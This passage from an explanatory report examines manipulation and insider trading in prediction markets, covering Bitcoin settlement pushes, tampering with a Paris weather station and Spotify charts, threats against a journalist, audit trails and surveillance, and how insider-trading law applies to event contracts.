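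The paper's first version appeared on June 30, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. On July 30, Polymarket announced that it would settle these contracts on an average price. The change took effect on August 7, with a 30-second average for the five-minute contract. A week later, Polymarket lengthened that average to 60 seconds. A push confined to the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price a sixth as much.

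In the 79 days before the 60-second rule began, the late burst on Binance was 30% above its old level. In the 79 days after, it was 13% above that level and no longer concentrated in the close windows. The wallets that the researchers had flagged just before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated windows before it and $8,000 after. Lucky gamblers' profits would also have collapsed, but luck can't explain the change on Binance. The researchers found little sign that manipulators had started spreading their trades over the full minute.

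Longer contracts are also less vulnerable to manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled by the same rule and attracted plenty of trading, but the burst at its close was only about 7%, with no reversal. By the end of a longer window, Bitcoin's price has usually moved too far for one push to change the outcome.

People who traded only Bitcoin seem to have suffered little harm. A push might move the price by a few hundredths of a percent, and market makers on Binance were willing to trade slightly more than usual at the close. In the model, this is because a late order is less likely to come from someone with private information, which makes it safer to fill but also makes the price less informative.

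In the model, ordinary customers can also lose even when no manipulator is present. Contract purchases are public, but the buyers are anonymous. Once someone has bought the contract, Binance's market makers treat a late Bitcoin purchase as a possible attempt to push the price, so they raise it by less than they otherwise would. Suppose one in five ordinary Bitcoin orders comes from someone with real information, and one in ten contract buyers is a manipulator. A sale followed by a purchase would normally return the price to its starting point and leave the contract an even bet. By the model's formula, the price recovers only about 81% of the way, so the contract is more likely to lose. Ordinary buyers can't make up for this by pushing the price, as a manipulator can.

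Bitcoin's price is one of the hardest to move in this way because so many people trade it. A similar contract on a thinly traded asset would be cheaper to manipulate and would distort the prices other traders get by more. Kalshi began listing fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August. CME Group, a large futures exchange, settles its hourly event contracts on an average over the last 30 seconds or the last minute, which should make them harder to manipulate.

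### When a price becomes news

Newspapers and broadcasters now routinely quote event-contract prices. Dow Jones has an exclusive arrangement with Polymarket that covers *The Wall Street Journal*, and CNN has one with Kalshi. A false price can therefore reach millions of people who have never placed a bet.

The best evidence on how often this might happen comes from Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*. They matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 to 6,990 English-language articles that mentioned prediction markets. Using a language model, they found 1,582 sentences that quoted market odds and tied 918 of them to a particular contract. Two people checked a sample of 303 model decisions and agreed with nearly all.

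They then looked for jumps of at least five points accompanied by unusually heavy trading in one direction, and found 44,976. Journalists quoted the market within seven days after about 1.4% of these jumps. Most of the jumps were probably responses to real news, and they did not try to separate those from manipulation, so 1.4% is not the rate at which journalists quote manipulated prices. A market's odds were about a third more likely to appear in an article after a jump than in an ordinary week, but the news that moved the price may also have prompted the article.

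Press coverage depended far more on a market's prominence than on the size of the jump. Journalists picked up 0.55% of jumps in the most obscure fifth of markets and 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. Prominent markets were also more expensive to move, as a five-point change typically came with about $57,000 of trading, compared with $5,200 in the obscure group. Someone who pushed obscure markets at random would need about 180 attempts and $940,000 of trading to expect one citation, compared with about 14 attempts and $820,000 in prominent markets.

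Ibrahim and Zaki conclude that the markets to worry about are the few that journalists already watch, and that a campaign or a government could easily afford the cost. The true cost may be much lower than their figure. The trader still owns the contracts and can sell them, so most of the money isn't spent. A campaign would also choose a market that reporters are already watching, such as the presidential contract on the night of a debate, rather than one at random. The study covers only written articles, so it misses prices shown just on television or social media.

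But other traders may push a manipulated price back before anybody quotes it. In the apparent attempt at manipulation on Intrade in October 2012, a large order lifted Mitt Romney's price from under 41 cents to almost 49. The price quickly fell back and the press barely noticed, according to Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, an essay by a researcher who discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi. The essay calculates that a little over $30,000 would have lifted JD Vance's price on Kalshi from 30 cents to 33 one afternoon in December 2025, probably only for a moment.

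Even a false price that reaches voters may not change many votes. Free Systems describes an experiment around the rerun of a tied Massachusetts legislative race, in which researchers told some voters that the previous result had come down to a single vote, and this barely affected turnout. According to the essay, accusations of rigging are likely to do more harm than the rigging itself. But the experiment only tested voters, and a supporter who overpays to make a race look close may be trying to impress donors, who have more reason than voters to care whether their candidate has a chance.

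### A weather station and a music chart

George Santos's bets hurt only other traders, but some attempts to make a contract pay have interfered with things that outsiders use.

On the evenings of April 6 and 15, 2026, the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris shot up and quickly fell again. Polymarket had contracts on the day's high in Paris. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on both days was more than double the usual amount. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* puts the winnings at $34,000, including $21,000 for one trader.

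The national weather agency, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on physical findings on an instrument as well as on the data. Travel Extra's headline mentions a hairdryer, which goes beyond that statement, and neither source proves that a bettor was responsible. If a bettor was responsible, this was settlement manipulation, because the weather in Paris stayed the same. Airport weather readings are also used by others, including pilots, who need the temperature to calculate how much thrust and runway a takeoff requires.

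The song case is better documented. In June, Kalshi had a market on which artists would reach number one on Spotify's daily US chart before the end of the month. Malcolm Todd's "Earrings" had spent weeks in the top five, and traders gave it about a 2.5% chance. On June 29 its streams rose by about 70% in a day, and it went to number one. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams that it judged artificial, without which the song would have been fourth. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity on prediction market* (2026) reports that Kalshi had already paid out on the market, where about $3 million had been traded. Nobody has suggested that Todd was involved.

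Davies (2026), *'The Whistleblower' Explains*, is the account of a trader who lost $4,500 on the song and so has an interest in the matter. Davies had noticed suspicious surges in two other songs over the preceding weekend and asked Kalshi not to pay out until somebody had investigated. Davies wrote again when "Earrings" won, and Kalshi's head of enforcement replied that only Spotify could say whether the streams were genuine and that there were plausible innocent reasons for them. Kalshi paid out minutes later.

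According to Davies, the value of outstanding contracts on "Earrings" grew from $2,000 to more than $70,000 in the days before the surge. That growth is suggestive, but Castle, a company that sells protection against bots, points out that there is no public proof linking the fake streams to the bets. Castle also explains why such a scheme is hard to stop. Spotify never agreed to settle bets and may not know which contracts depend on its charts. It can correct a chart two days late without much harm to listeners, but a trader only needs the false number to stay up until the exchange pays. Other contracts depend on viewing hours on the streaming site Twitch, or on a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes.

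The money at stake on "Earrings" was trivial compared with Spotify's business, but Spotify had to investigate the streams and promise extra checks on its charts, while Kalshi collected the trading fees. A song falsely ranked number one also displaces another artist's song that earned the position.

### Pitchers

The clearest allegations of rigging an event to win bets come from baseball, and they involve sportsbooks rather than event contracts. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with taking bribes to throw particular pitches. Gamblers who knew about the pitches in advance allegedly won at least $450,000 by betting that a pitch would be a ball or would travel below a certain speed. Both players pleaded not guilty.

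The indictment fits the theory that small events are the cheapest to rig. Prosecutors say Ortiz received $5,000 for throwing one ball in June 2025. They also say Clase meant to throw a ball on another pitch, but the batter swung at it and the gamblers lost. A player can easily justify throwing a single ball because it rarely decides a game, but teammates, opponents and fans have an interest in every pitch being thrown honestly.

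The sportsbooks lost the money in this case, and they had some ways to protect themselves. After the indictment, the major sportsbooks agreed with the league to cap bets on individual pitches at $200 and exclude those bets from parlays. On an exchange, a gambler's winnings would come from market makers and other customers, but the harm to baseball would be the same.

### A reporter whose wording was worth millions

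Some contracts depend on how a journalist describes an event. On March 10, 2026, an Iranian missile exploded in a forest near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that it had hit an open area and injured nobody. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract's rules said that an intercepted missile didn't count, so anyone who had bet on No would win only if the explosion had come from the falling debris of an intercepted missile.

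*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers emailed Fabian to ask for a correction, politely at first. Somebody circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have placed bets and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Then a man calling himself Haim sent WhatsApp messages that mentioned Fabian's neighborhood, parents and siblings. If the report cost his group $900,000, he wrote, "we will invest no less than that to finish you."

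Fabian did not change the report and went to the police, who opened an investigation. Polymarket condemned the threats and said that it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) adds that the *Washington Post* reviewed one of the messages.

This case is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these contracts are side bets. Fabian owned no contracts and had no say in their terms. The harm depends little on the total amount at stake, because one trader with a large position is enough to cause it. Fabian also worries that another reporter might accept the money. That would deceive readers during a war, and it would be much less visible than a death threat.

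In 2003, critics' fear that terrorists would profit from their own attacks stopped a market before it opened. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have traded on political and military developments in the Middle East. Robin Hanson was one of its designers. On July 28, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced it as a way to bet on terrorism, and pointed to examples on its website that included the assassination of Yasser Arafat. The Pentagon canceled the project the next day.

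Nobody ever traded on the Policy Analysis Market, so it is not evidence that the critics were right. The planned stakes were small, and an attack would have cost far more than anyone could have won. Fabian's case also differed from what the senators had imagined, because the missile would have landed whether or not anybody had bet on it, and the traders targeted the person who described it.

### Archegos and the price of borrowing

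None of these cases caused losses to spread from one financial firm to another, as stock market manipulation can. The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 is an example of such a spread.

Archegos managed the private fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. It bet heavily on a few companies, including the media group ViacomCBS, through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank usually buys the shares and passes every gain and loss on to the client, who puts up only part of the price. Prosecutors said Hwang used this borrowing to drive prices up. As the positions gained value, Archegos could borrow against them to buy more.

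At the peak, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and about $160 billion of exposure, so a 22.5% fall in its positions was enough to wipe it out. In late March, ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares and its price dropped. Archegos could not meet the banks' demands for more cash. The banks sold the shares they were holding for it, which pushed prices down further. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024.

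A trader who tried the same plan with fully paid event contracts would run out of money much sooner, because $36 billion would buy only $36 billion of contracts. If the price fell, the trader would lose money but owe nothing, so no bank would have to sell in a hurry.

Requiring traders to pay for their bets in full has no effect on what they do outside the exchange. They can still fund their bets by borrowing on a credit card. Many people also trade Bitcoin with borrowed money, so a trader who pushes its price to change how a five-minute contract settles could in principle force some of them to sell. Full payment also did not protect Fabian.

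The protection also depends on trading without margin, which may not last. The CFTC raised the question of allowing margin trading in March 2026, and it is unclear whether the agency has allowed any since.

Margin would be riskier on an event contract than on most shares. If a customer puts down 20 cents to buy a Yes contract at 90 cents, the broker lends the other 70. A broker who lends against shares can usually sell them as the price falls, before the customer's money runs out. An event contract can drop from 90 cents to nothing the moment a field goal misses, and the broker would have to recover the 70 cents from the customer or absorb the loss. Brokers could demand almost full payment as settlement approached, but if a surprise could settle the contract at any time, they would have to demand it from the start.

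## Audit trails and surveillance: what investigators can reconstruct

The researchers who found the late bursts of Bitcoin buying could see the trades on both Binance and Polymarket, but they had to infer from profits which wallets belonged to manipulators, and they could not match any wallet to a Binance account. An investigator with legal powers can find out more. To bring a case, they must establish which trades took place, who made them, and what the trader did wrong. Stock exchanges, registered event-contract exchanges and blockchains all keep good records of the trades. These records differ much more in what they reveal about the trader's identity, and none of them show what the trader did wrong.

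### Recording the trades

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed almost five months to publish an explanation, partly because exchanges and brokers each kept their own records. In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to build a single database of orders in shares and listed stock options, called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

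The database tracks each order from the moment a broker receives it, through every change and transfer to another firm, until it is filled or canceled. Brokers must submit each day's records by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and together they submit hundreds of billions of records a day. Canceled orders matter because some manipulators create a false impression of supply or demand by placing large orders they never intend to trade on, a practice called spoofing.

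The database costs roughly $250 million a year, and the industry has fought over who pays. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. A federal appeals court threw out the plan in July 2025 because the SEC had not justified that choice and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. That ruling was about funding, but a lawsuit filed in Texas in 2024 argued that the whole database is an unconstitutional search of investors' affairs.

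Event contracts have no equivalent database. Each registered exchange keeps its own audit trail, which CFTC rules require to be complete enough to follow a customer's order from receipt to execution or cancellation. Each exchange must also run an automated surveillance system that processes each day's orders and trades within 24 hours. An investigator can therefore reconstruct trading on one exchange about as well as in the stock market. But an investigator who suspects that someone traded on both Kalshi and Polymarket's US platform has to combine two sets of records.

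Exchanges also had to follow the CFTC's swap reporting rules, because the agency treats event contracts as swaps, though most exchanges obtained relief. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, explains that these rules require exchanges to report prices in real time and send fuller details to swap data repositories, which are central databases of swap trades. Regulators designed the system after the 2008 financial crisis for large private deals between banks, and it is poorly suited to a $50 bet on the Fed.

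From 2017 on, CFTC staff issued letters promising not to recommend enforcement against particular exchanges for skipping swap reporting. In May 2026 they replaced these with one letter on uniform terms. According to the law firm Willkie, the letter lasts until exchanges have to comply with a permanent rule. Charltons Quantum lists Kalshi, Polymarket US and CME among the exchanges covered.

The relief left a fairly small gap in supervision. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Standardizes Swap-Reporting Relief for Event Contracts*, an exchange still had to publish the time, contract, quantity and price of each trade promptly, and send the CFTC the transaction data that futures exchanges send. The bigger weakness was that these data did not always have to identify the trader.

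Nobody can secretly change trades after they are recorded on a blockchain, but Polymarket's blockchain record omits offers that traders place and then cancel. Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and writes only the completed trades to the blockchain. An investigator looking for spoofing would therefore need Polymarket's internal records, just as they would need Kalshi's.

### Naming the trader

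The Consolidated Audit Trail gives each customer a code, derived from their taxpayer number, that stays the same at every broker. Someone who spreads purchases across three brokers therefore appears as one buyer. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers, because storing them centrally would attract hackers. Investigators now have to ask the broker who placed a suspicious trade. Brokers have answered such requests for decades, so this slows investigations but rarely stops them.

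The CFTC has moved in the opposite direction by proposing to require reporting of prediction market traders' employers and occupations. Breen, in *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*, explains that under existing rules an exchange has to hand over data identifying a trader only if it already keeps them. The rule made sense when futures orders came through brokers, who reported their large customers separately. Most event-contract customers trade directly, so there may be no broker to ask.

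Registered exchanges know their customers' names but have generally not known where those customers work. Kalshi announced employment checks in 2026, but only for selected markets where inside information is especially valuable.

In July 2026 the CFTC formally proposed making exchanges collect much more information about their customers, and it approved a final rule on November 23. According to Seward & Kissel's *CFTC Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Prediction Markets*, the proposal required each customer's name, physical address, email address, phone number, occupation and employer. It also covered anyone who guarantees the account or has a financial interest of at least 10% in it. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, reports the same list in the final rule and adds that exchanges must send the information to the CFTC in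 a file by 9 a.m. each day.

The proposal would also have made exchanges keep the information for the life of the contract and at least five years afterward. The commodities statute already requires a registered exchange to keep its records for at least five years, so it matters little whether that wording was adopted.

The timetable changed. The proposal set a general deadline of 60 days after publication of the final rule, with a later date only for reports on large traders. The final rule gives exchanges 12 months to start the identity files. Basis Desk's *CFTC Finalizes Event Contract Reporting Rule* (2026), an article written by software from the CFTC's documents, gives the same deadlines as Gayed. Tupikova reports a date of January 29, 2027, which is 60 days after November 30, 2026, so the identity files should start around the end of November 2027.

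Only part of the rule therefore takes effect in January, when exchanges must start publishing each trade on their websites as soon as technologically practicable. They must also tell the CFTC, by noon on the next business day, how each contract settled and which data source they used. Reports on large positions start on July 26, 2027.

The large-position reports will miss most small insiders. Seward & Kissel describe a proposed threshold of 125,000 contracts, high enough to exclude the vast majority of retail traders. A trader who makes $400,000 on contracts bought at seven cents holds about 430,000 of them, well above the threshold, but one who makes $21,000 on contracts bought at five cents holds only about 22,000. The identity files are more useful for finding small insiders because they cover ordinary customers too.

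An exchange that has traders' employers on file can block or question a trade when, for example, a DoorDash employee buys contracts on DoorDash's quarterly deliveries. The CFTC also expects these records to help it detect wash trading and connect accounts on different exchanges that list similar contracts, since the same phone number or address may appear on more than one account.

The check is weaker when the employer is large. A soldier might truthfully enter "US Army", as hundreds of thousands of others could, and very few of them know about any given raid. Customers can also lie, leave an old job on file, or pass a tip to a relative in an unrelated job. A lie at least gives prosecutors some evidence, because it is hard to explain why an innocent trader would hide an employer. But an exchange that relies on the employer field to identify insiders will mostly catch careless ones.

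None of these rules covers the unnamed wallets on Polymarket's international market. But a wallet's owner usually has to buy cryptocurrency and convert the winnings back into dollars, often through a company that checks its customers' identities. Investigators can trace the payments to that company and demand the owner's name. The trail may end if the owner used a foreign company that doesn't cooperate, or a service that mixes many people's money to make its origin hard to trace.

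Blockchain records are permanent, so investigators may be able to identify a wallet owner who is anonymous today if, years later, the owner makes a mistake that links the wallet to a bank account.

### Records that do not meet

Suppose an employee in DoorDash's finance department learns that deliveries fell sharply last quarter. The employee could short DoorDash shares or buy options that pay if the price falls. Either trade would enter the Consolidated Audit Trail the next morning. If the employee instead bought No contracts on whether deliveries will beat a stated figure, that trade would enter the exchange's audit trail, and later the CFTC's files.

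If the employee trades both options and event contracts, neither record shows the full amount. A modest options purchase may look like an ordinary bet on the company's earnings, and a modest event-contract position may fall well below any reporting threshold. Two such trades by one person on the same afternoon would look more suspicious, but no regulator has a single system that would routinely link them.

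The two systems would also be hard to join. The stock database identifies people by a code derived from a taxpayer number and no longer holds most of their names. The CFTC's new files identify people by name, address, email and phone number, and have no field for a taxpayer number. To match people across the two, an investigator would first have to ask brokers for the names behind thousands of codes.

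Some brokers, such as Robinhood, could match a customer's share trades with their event-contract trades, because they can see both. A customer who trades shares on Robinhood but event contracts directly on Kalshi escapes this check, even unintentionally. The SEC and the CFTC can ask each other for records, but someone has to suspect wrongdoing first.

The gap is more serious for contracts that depend on a price in another market. A trader could buy a five-minute Bitcoin contract on Polymarket and then push up Bitcoin's price on Binance. The Polymarket trade is public but doesn't show the trader's name. Binance knows its customer's name but has little reason to connect a small purchase just before the contract settles with a bet elsewhere. An investigator needs both records, because neither trade is abusive on its own.

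### Alarms designed for shares

Even complete records with names attached are useless until investigators work out which trades to examine. Stock-market regulators have spent decades on this problem. Robert DeNault, Kalshi's head of enforcement, and Daniel Taylor, an accounting professor at the Wharton School, describe the main tools in *Prediction Market Surveillance*. FINRA's SONAR and the SEC's ATLAS look for trading ahead of corporate news. If a drug company's shares jump 40% on the results of a clinical trial, these systems can identify who bought shortly beforehand and compare those purchases with the buyers' usual trading.

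The person typically caught has never traded options before, borrows as much as possible and spends it all on one company's options just before an announcement. The SEC uses another system, Artemis, to find people whose trades succeed too often, such as an employee of a law firm who trades on one client's merger after another.

DeNault and Taylor argue that all of these methods work poorly on event contracts. DeNault's employer has an interest in showing that it needs its own methods, but most of the argument is arithmetic that readers can check.

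Hardly anyone knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day. An insider knows one thing that affects the price, such as the coming earnings figure, but other events, such as a chief executive's resignation or a fall in the whole market, may move the price the wrong way in the meantime. The insider therefore does best to wait until just before the announcement, though even then the trade can fail. In several SEC cases, hackers stole earnings releases from newswire services before publication, and some of the trades based on them lost money.

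An insider in an event market may know the outcome itself. DeNault and Taylor give the example of contracts on the restaurant chain Sweetgreen's quarterly profit margin. A finance employee who has seen the margin knows whether the contract will pay $1 or nothing, and a resignation or market crash won't change that. The employee gains nothing by waiting, and the information could leak or the price could move in the meantime, so the best strategy is to buy at once.

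Suppose the employee sees the margin on July 15 and buys at 50 cents, and the company publishes it on August 6. By then the price has drifted up to 85 cents because other people have heard something or copied the trades, so the announcement moves it by only 15 cents. A system that waits for a big jump and then checks the previous two days would miss the employee, because the jump is small and the purchase was made three weeks earlier. Academic screens that look for bets made shortly before an event would also miss it.

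DeNault and Taylor don't claim that every insider trades early. The secret often forms late, as with an election count or a Fed decision, and in those cases the stock-market method works reasonably well. A lone insider who learns early also has a reason to spread out the purchases, as the standard models of informed trading predict. The trades could therefore fall anywhere between the day the insider learns the secret and the day the public does.

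Once a contract has settled, the exchange can rank its traders by profit and examine when and how each one bought, however early that was. By then, the money may be gone. A registered exchange can still fine a customer who has withdrawn the winnings, because it has a name and an address, but an on-chain venue may have only an empty wallet.

The size of a price move is also hard to judge in prediction markets. A 40% rise in a large company's shares is plainly a big event. DeNault and Taylor point out that a 40% rise takes a contract from 5 cents to 7, or from 50 to 70, and that a contract at 80 cents can't rise by 40% at all. The move from 5 to 7 may be noise in a thin market, whereas the move from 50 to 70 means traders have changed their minds.

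Percentage price changes depend on which side of the contract one measures. When Yes rises from 90 cents to 95, it gains less than 6%, while No falls from 10 cents to 5 and loses half its value. An alarm set at 40% would flag the change in No but not the one in Yes.

Measuring price moves in cents treats the two sides alike, but it understates moves near the ends of the scale. A rise from 50 to 70 cents takes the odds from even to a little better than two to one. A rise from 90 to 95 cents takes them from nine to one to 19 to one. Both changes roughly double the odds, so it takes news of about the same strength to justify either, although one is 20 cents and the other is 5.

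DeNault and Taylor propose measuring what the trade was worth to the trader. Someone who puts $1,000 into contracts at 5 cents gets 20,000 of them and makes $19,000 if the event happens. The same $1,000 at 80 cents buys 1,250 contracts and makes $250. The exchange can then set its threshold in dollars of profit, which is closer to what the other traders lost. But a threshold high enough to be practical will miss insiders who keep their bets small.

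Win rates are the most misleading of the three. DeNault and Taylor put the normal ceiling for a stock trader without inside information at about 70%, and call that generous. In an event market, the normal rate depends on the price. Someone without inside information who makes 50 purchases at 95 cents, each on a separate event, should win 47 or 48 of them if the prices are right. That trader makes no money on average, because each win earns 5 cents and each loss costs 95. About one such trader in 13 would win all 50.

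Some traders deliberately buy contracts at 98 cents when the result is all but certain, wait for settlement, and collect 2 cents on each. DeNault and Taylor call the strategy "bonding" because it resembles lending money for a small, fairly safe return. A system that searched for unusual win rates would flag many of these traders.

It would also overlook much better suspects. Suppose someone makes 50 purchases at 20 cents and wins 20 of them, doubling their money. The win rate is only 40%, far below the stock-market ceiling, but a trader without an edge would expect ten wins and would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning at least 20.

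Some academic screens correct both mistakes by comparing a trader's wins with the number that the prices implied. But the comparison needs many separate bets, so it can detect a law-firm employee who trades on a string of mergers, not somebody who has inside information only once.

Macey and Enriques are more optimistic about blockchains. They are right, at least, that anomalies are easier to spot on-chain than in the stock market. Academics, journalists, rival traders and thousands of others can examine every Polymarket trade without permission, which is how the public noticed the Maduro wallet. On a stock exchange, an odd trade goes unnoticed unless a regulator or the exchange is looking.

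But people watching the same trades can disagree about which ones look suspicious. Researchers using the same public Polymarket data have reported very different numbers of suspects, and they usually can't identify any of them. Kalshi's investigators see fewer markets, but they can look up a customer, check the employer and call to ask about a trade. Suspicious trades are therefore easier to spot on an on-chain venue, but a registered exchange is better able to find out whether the suspicion is justified and to clear traders who were merely lucky.

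### What no trading record contains

Investigators use emails, phone records, calendars and witnesses to show that a particular trader had inside information and broke a duty by using it. Trading records help only by identifying which traders to investigate.

In the stock market, investigators can start with the companies involved. After a merger, FINRA commonly asks the companies and their advisers who knew about the deal and when each person learned of it. It can later send them a list of people who traded at suspicious times and ask whether anyone recognizes a name. An employee of the target's law firm may spot a college roommate. The method works because a limited number of people know about a merger in advance and the companies want to help.

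An exchange could do the same for some event contracts. DoorDash knows who sees its delivery figures early, and probably has the same reasons to cooperate as it does when its shares are involved. DeNault and Taylor also mention contracts on whether senior officials such as Pam Bondi or Tulsi Gabbard would leave their jobs. People who might know in advance include the official, relatives, White House staff and any reporter they confided in, and nobody keeps a list of them. For a military raid, the government does have a list of people with access, but it is unlikely to share it with an exchange.

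Ease of investigation varies more between contracts than between venues. A Kalshi contract on a company's quarterly figures may be easier to investigate than many share trades, because it depends on one number that a known group of people saw. A Kalshi contract on a resignation may be almost impossible to investigate, even though its audit trail is equally good.

Tampering is even harder to detect from trades, because the trader may not have had any information to leak. If a pitcher deliberately throws a ball instead of a strike and a friend bets on it, the record contains only a bet and a bad pitch. Investigators can use the audit trail to establish that the friend bought 50,000 contracts at 20 cents two minutes before the pitch. To prove the pitch was deliberate, they need the messages between the two, and there may be none if they spoke in person.

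The new settlement reports help a little. From January, an exchange must tell the CFTC which source it used, which makes it easier to see that many contracts depend on one airport thermometer or music chart. If the rule had applied in June, Kalshi's report on the "Earrings" market would have named Spotify's chart as the source and correctly reported the result, but the fake streams would still have appeared only in Spotify's own data.

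Nor could trading records distinguish a warm evening in Paris from a warmed instrument. For that, Météo-France had to inspect the weather station.

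## Enforcement cases: how far insider-trading law reaches event contracts

Even when investigators know who made a trade and what the trader knew, a court has to decide whether the trade was illegal. American law treats illegal insider trading as a kind of fraud, which judges have defined almost entirely in cases about company shares. Since April 2026, federal prosecutors have tried to apply the same ideas to event contracts. Their case is strongest when the trader had promised to keep the information secret, but even then they face the questions of whether the information was anyone's property and whether federal law covers the contract.

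### Whose trust the trader betrayed

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, prohibits fraud in connection with buying or selling a security but does not mention insider trading. The Supreme Court explained in three cases when trading on secret information is fraud.

Vincent Chiarella worked for a printer that produced the documents for takeover bids. The bidders disguised the names of their targets, but Chiarella worked them out, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. In 1980 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It held that keeping quiet is fraud only if the trader has a duty to speak, and Chiarella owed no duty to the strangers who sold him their shares. A company director does owe one, because the people on the other side of the director's trades are the company's shareholders. Lawyers call this basis for liability the classical theory.

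Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst, learned from a former officer of an insurance company that its accounts were a massive fraud. Dirks investigated and told clients, who sold their shares before the public found out. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that someone who receives a tip takes on the insider's duty only if the insider breached that duty for personal benefit and the recipient knew or should have known of the breach. Dirks's source wanted to expose a fraud, so Dirks had done nothing illegal.

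James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, since the firm represented the bidder. But in 1997 the Supreme Court held, under what is called the misappropriation theory, that he had defrauded the firm and its client by pretending to be loyal while using their secret for himself. Because the fraud is the deception, a trader who tells the source about the plan to trade does not commit it.

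Until 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, derivatives law banned insider trading only by employees of the CFTC and of the entities it registers. Congress widened the law that year, and in 2011 the CFTC adopted Rule 180.1, modeled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5.

Under Rule 180.1, trading on private information is illegal only if it involves deception, which usually means breaking a duty. The CFTC did not want to require everyone to trade on equal information, because businesses use derivatives to act on what they privately know. For example, a grain company that is about to buy a lot of wheat can legitimately buy wheat futures first.

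The classical theory of insider trading is of little use for event contracts, because someone who buys a Yes contract on a Fed rate cut has no relationship with the person who takes the No side. Cases therefore rest on the misappropriation theory, and each depends on where the trader got the secret and what the trader owed the source. For example, a Fed economist who trades on confidential information about the rate decision breaches a duty to the Fed, but a passenger who trades after overhearing the economist on a train probably breaches no duty.

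### Employees

Employees are the simplest case, because the secret information comes from the employer, which nearly always has a confidentiality policy. One of the two Kalshi customers in the CFTC's February 2026 advisory worked for a company affiliated with a YouTube channel and traded contracts on the channel's videos. Kalshi became suspicious because the employee kept winning at long odds. It fined the employee about $20,000 and suspended them for two years. The CFTC described the trades as a potential violation of Rule 180.1 but had not brought its own case by April.

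The case against Michele Spagnuolo, the Google engineer, follows the same theory but involves much more money. The CFTC and federal prosecutors in Manhattan allege that he used internal search data to bet on Google's annual "Year in Search" rankings. In December 2025, people watching Polymarket's ledger pointed out an account that was right about nearly every ranking and had won roughly the sum prosecutors now allege. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* reports that in July 2026 defense lawyers told a judge they were considering several defenses.

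Suspicion has also fallen on people close to OpenAI. In February 2026, Wired reported on an analysis by Unusual Whales, a firm that sells trading data, which found that 13 wallets with no trading history bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025. In all, the firm flagged 77 positions around OpenAI's announcements. Wired also reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. The company did not say which trades the employee had made, so outsiders can't tell whether the browser bets were among them.

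An employer can dismiss someone for breaking a company policy without showing that the trades were a federal crime. In a prosecution, it would matter whether the OpenAI wallets belonged to one employee, several employees, or an employee's friends. If they belonged to friends, prosecutors would have to prove that the employee had passed on the secret for some personal benefit, as Dirks v. SEC requires.

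### People who bet on their own plans

The other customer in the CFTC's advisory was a candidate for governor of California who traded a contract on their own candidacy. The trade was easy to find because the candidate had posted a video about it. Kalshi fined the candidate $2,246.36 and suspended them for five years. Akin's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Kalshi also fined a candidate in Virginia's Democratic Senate primary $6,229.30 for the same thing.

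Misappropriation doesn't fit these cases. A candidate who secretly intends to drop out has valuable information, but it is the candidate's own, so trading on it betrays no one's confidence. The candidates broke a Kalshi rule that bars anyone with influence over an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale," but federal law has no such rule.

The CFTC nevertheless suggested in its advisory that the California candidate might have violated Rule 180.1 through a "manipulative scheme or artifice to defraud," but did not explain how. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least one commentator doubts the theory would work, and concludes that Congress may have to act if it wants federal law to cover everything Kalshi prohibits.

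In the case against George Santos, the CFTC could also rely on his misleading statements. According to Akin's account of the CFTC's order, Santos began buying Yes contracts on February 12, 2026, in a market on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Early on February 22 he asked his followers on X whether he should wear "a muted or serious suit" or a bedazzled one. The Yes price rose sharply within hours, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.

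The next day Santos posted that his trip had become a nightmare and that the weather might cancel the address, and the price fell. Hours later he released a video insisting he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he started buying No contracts. On the day of the speech he posted that watching it from an airport television was not part of the plan. The No price jumped, and he sold those contracts too.

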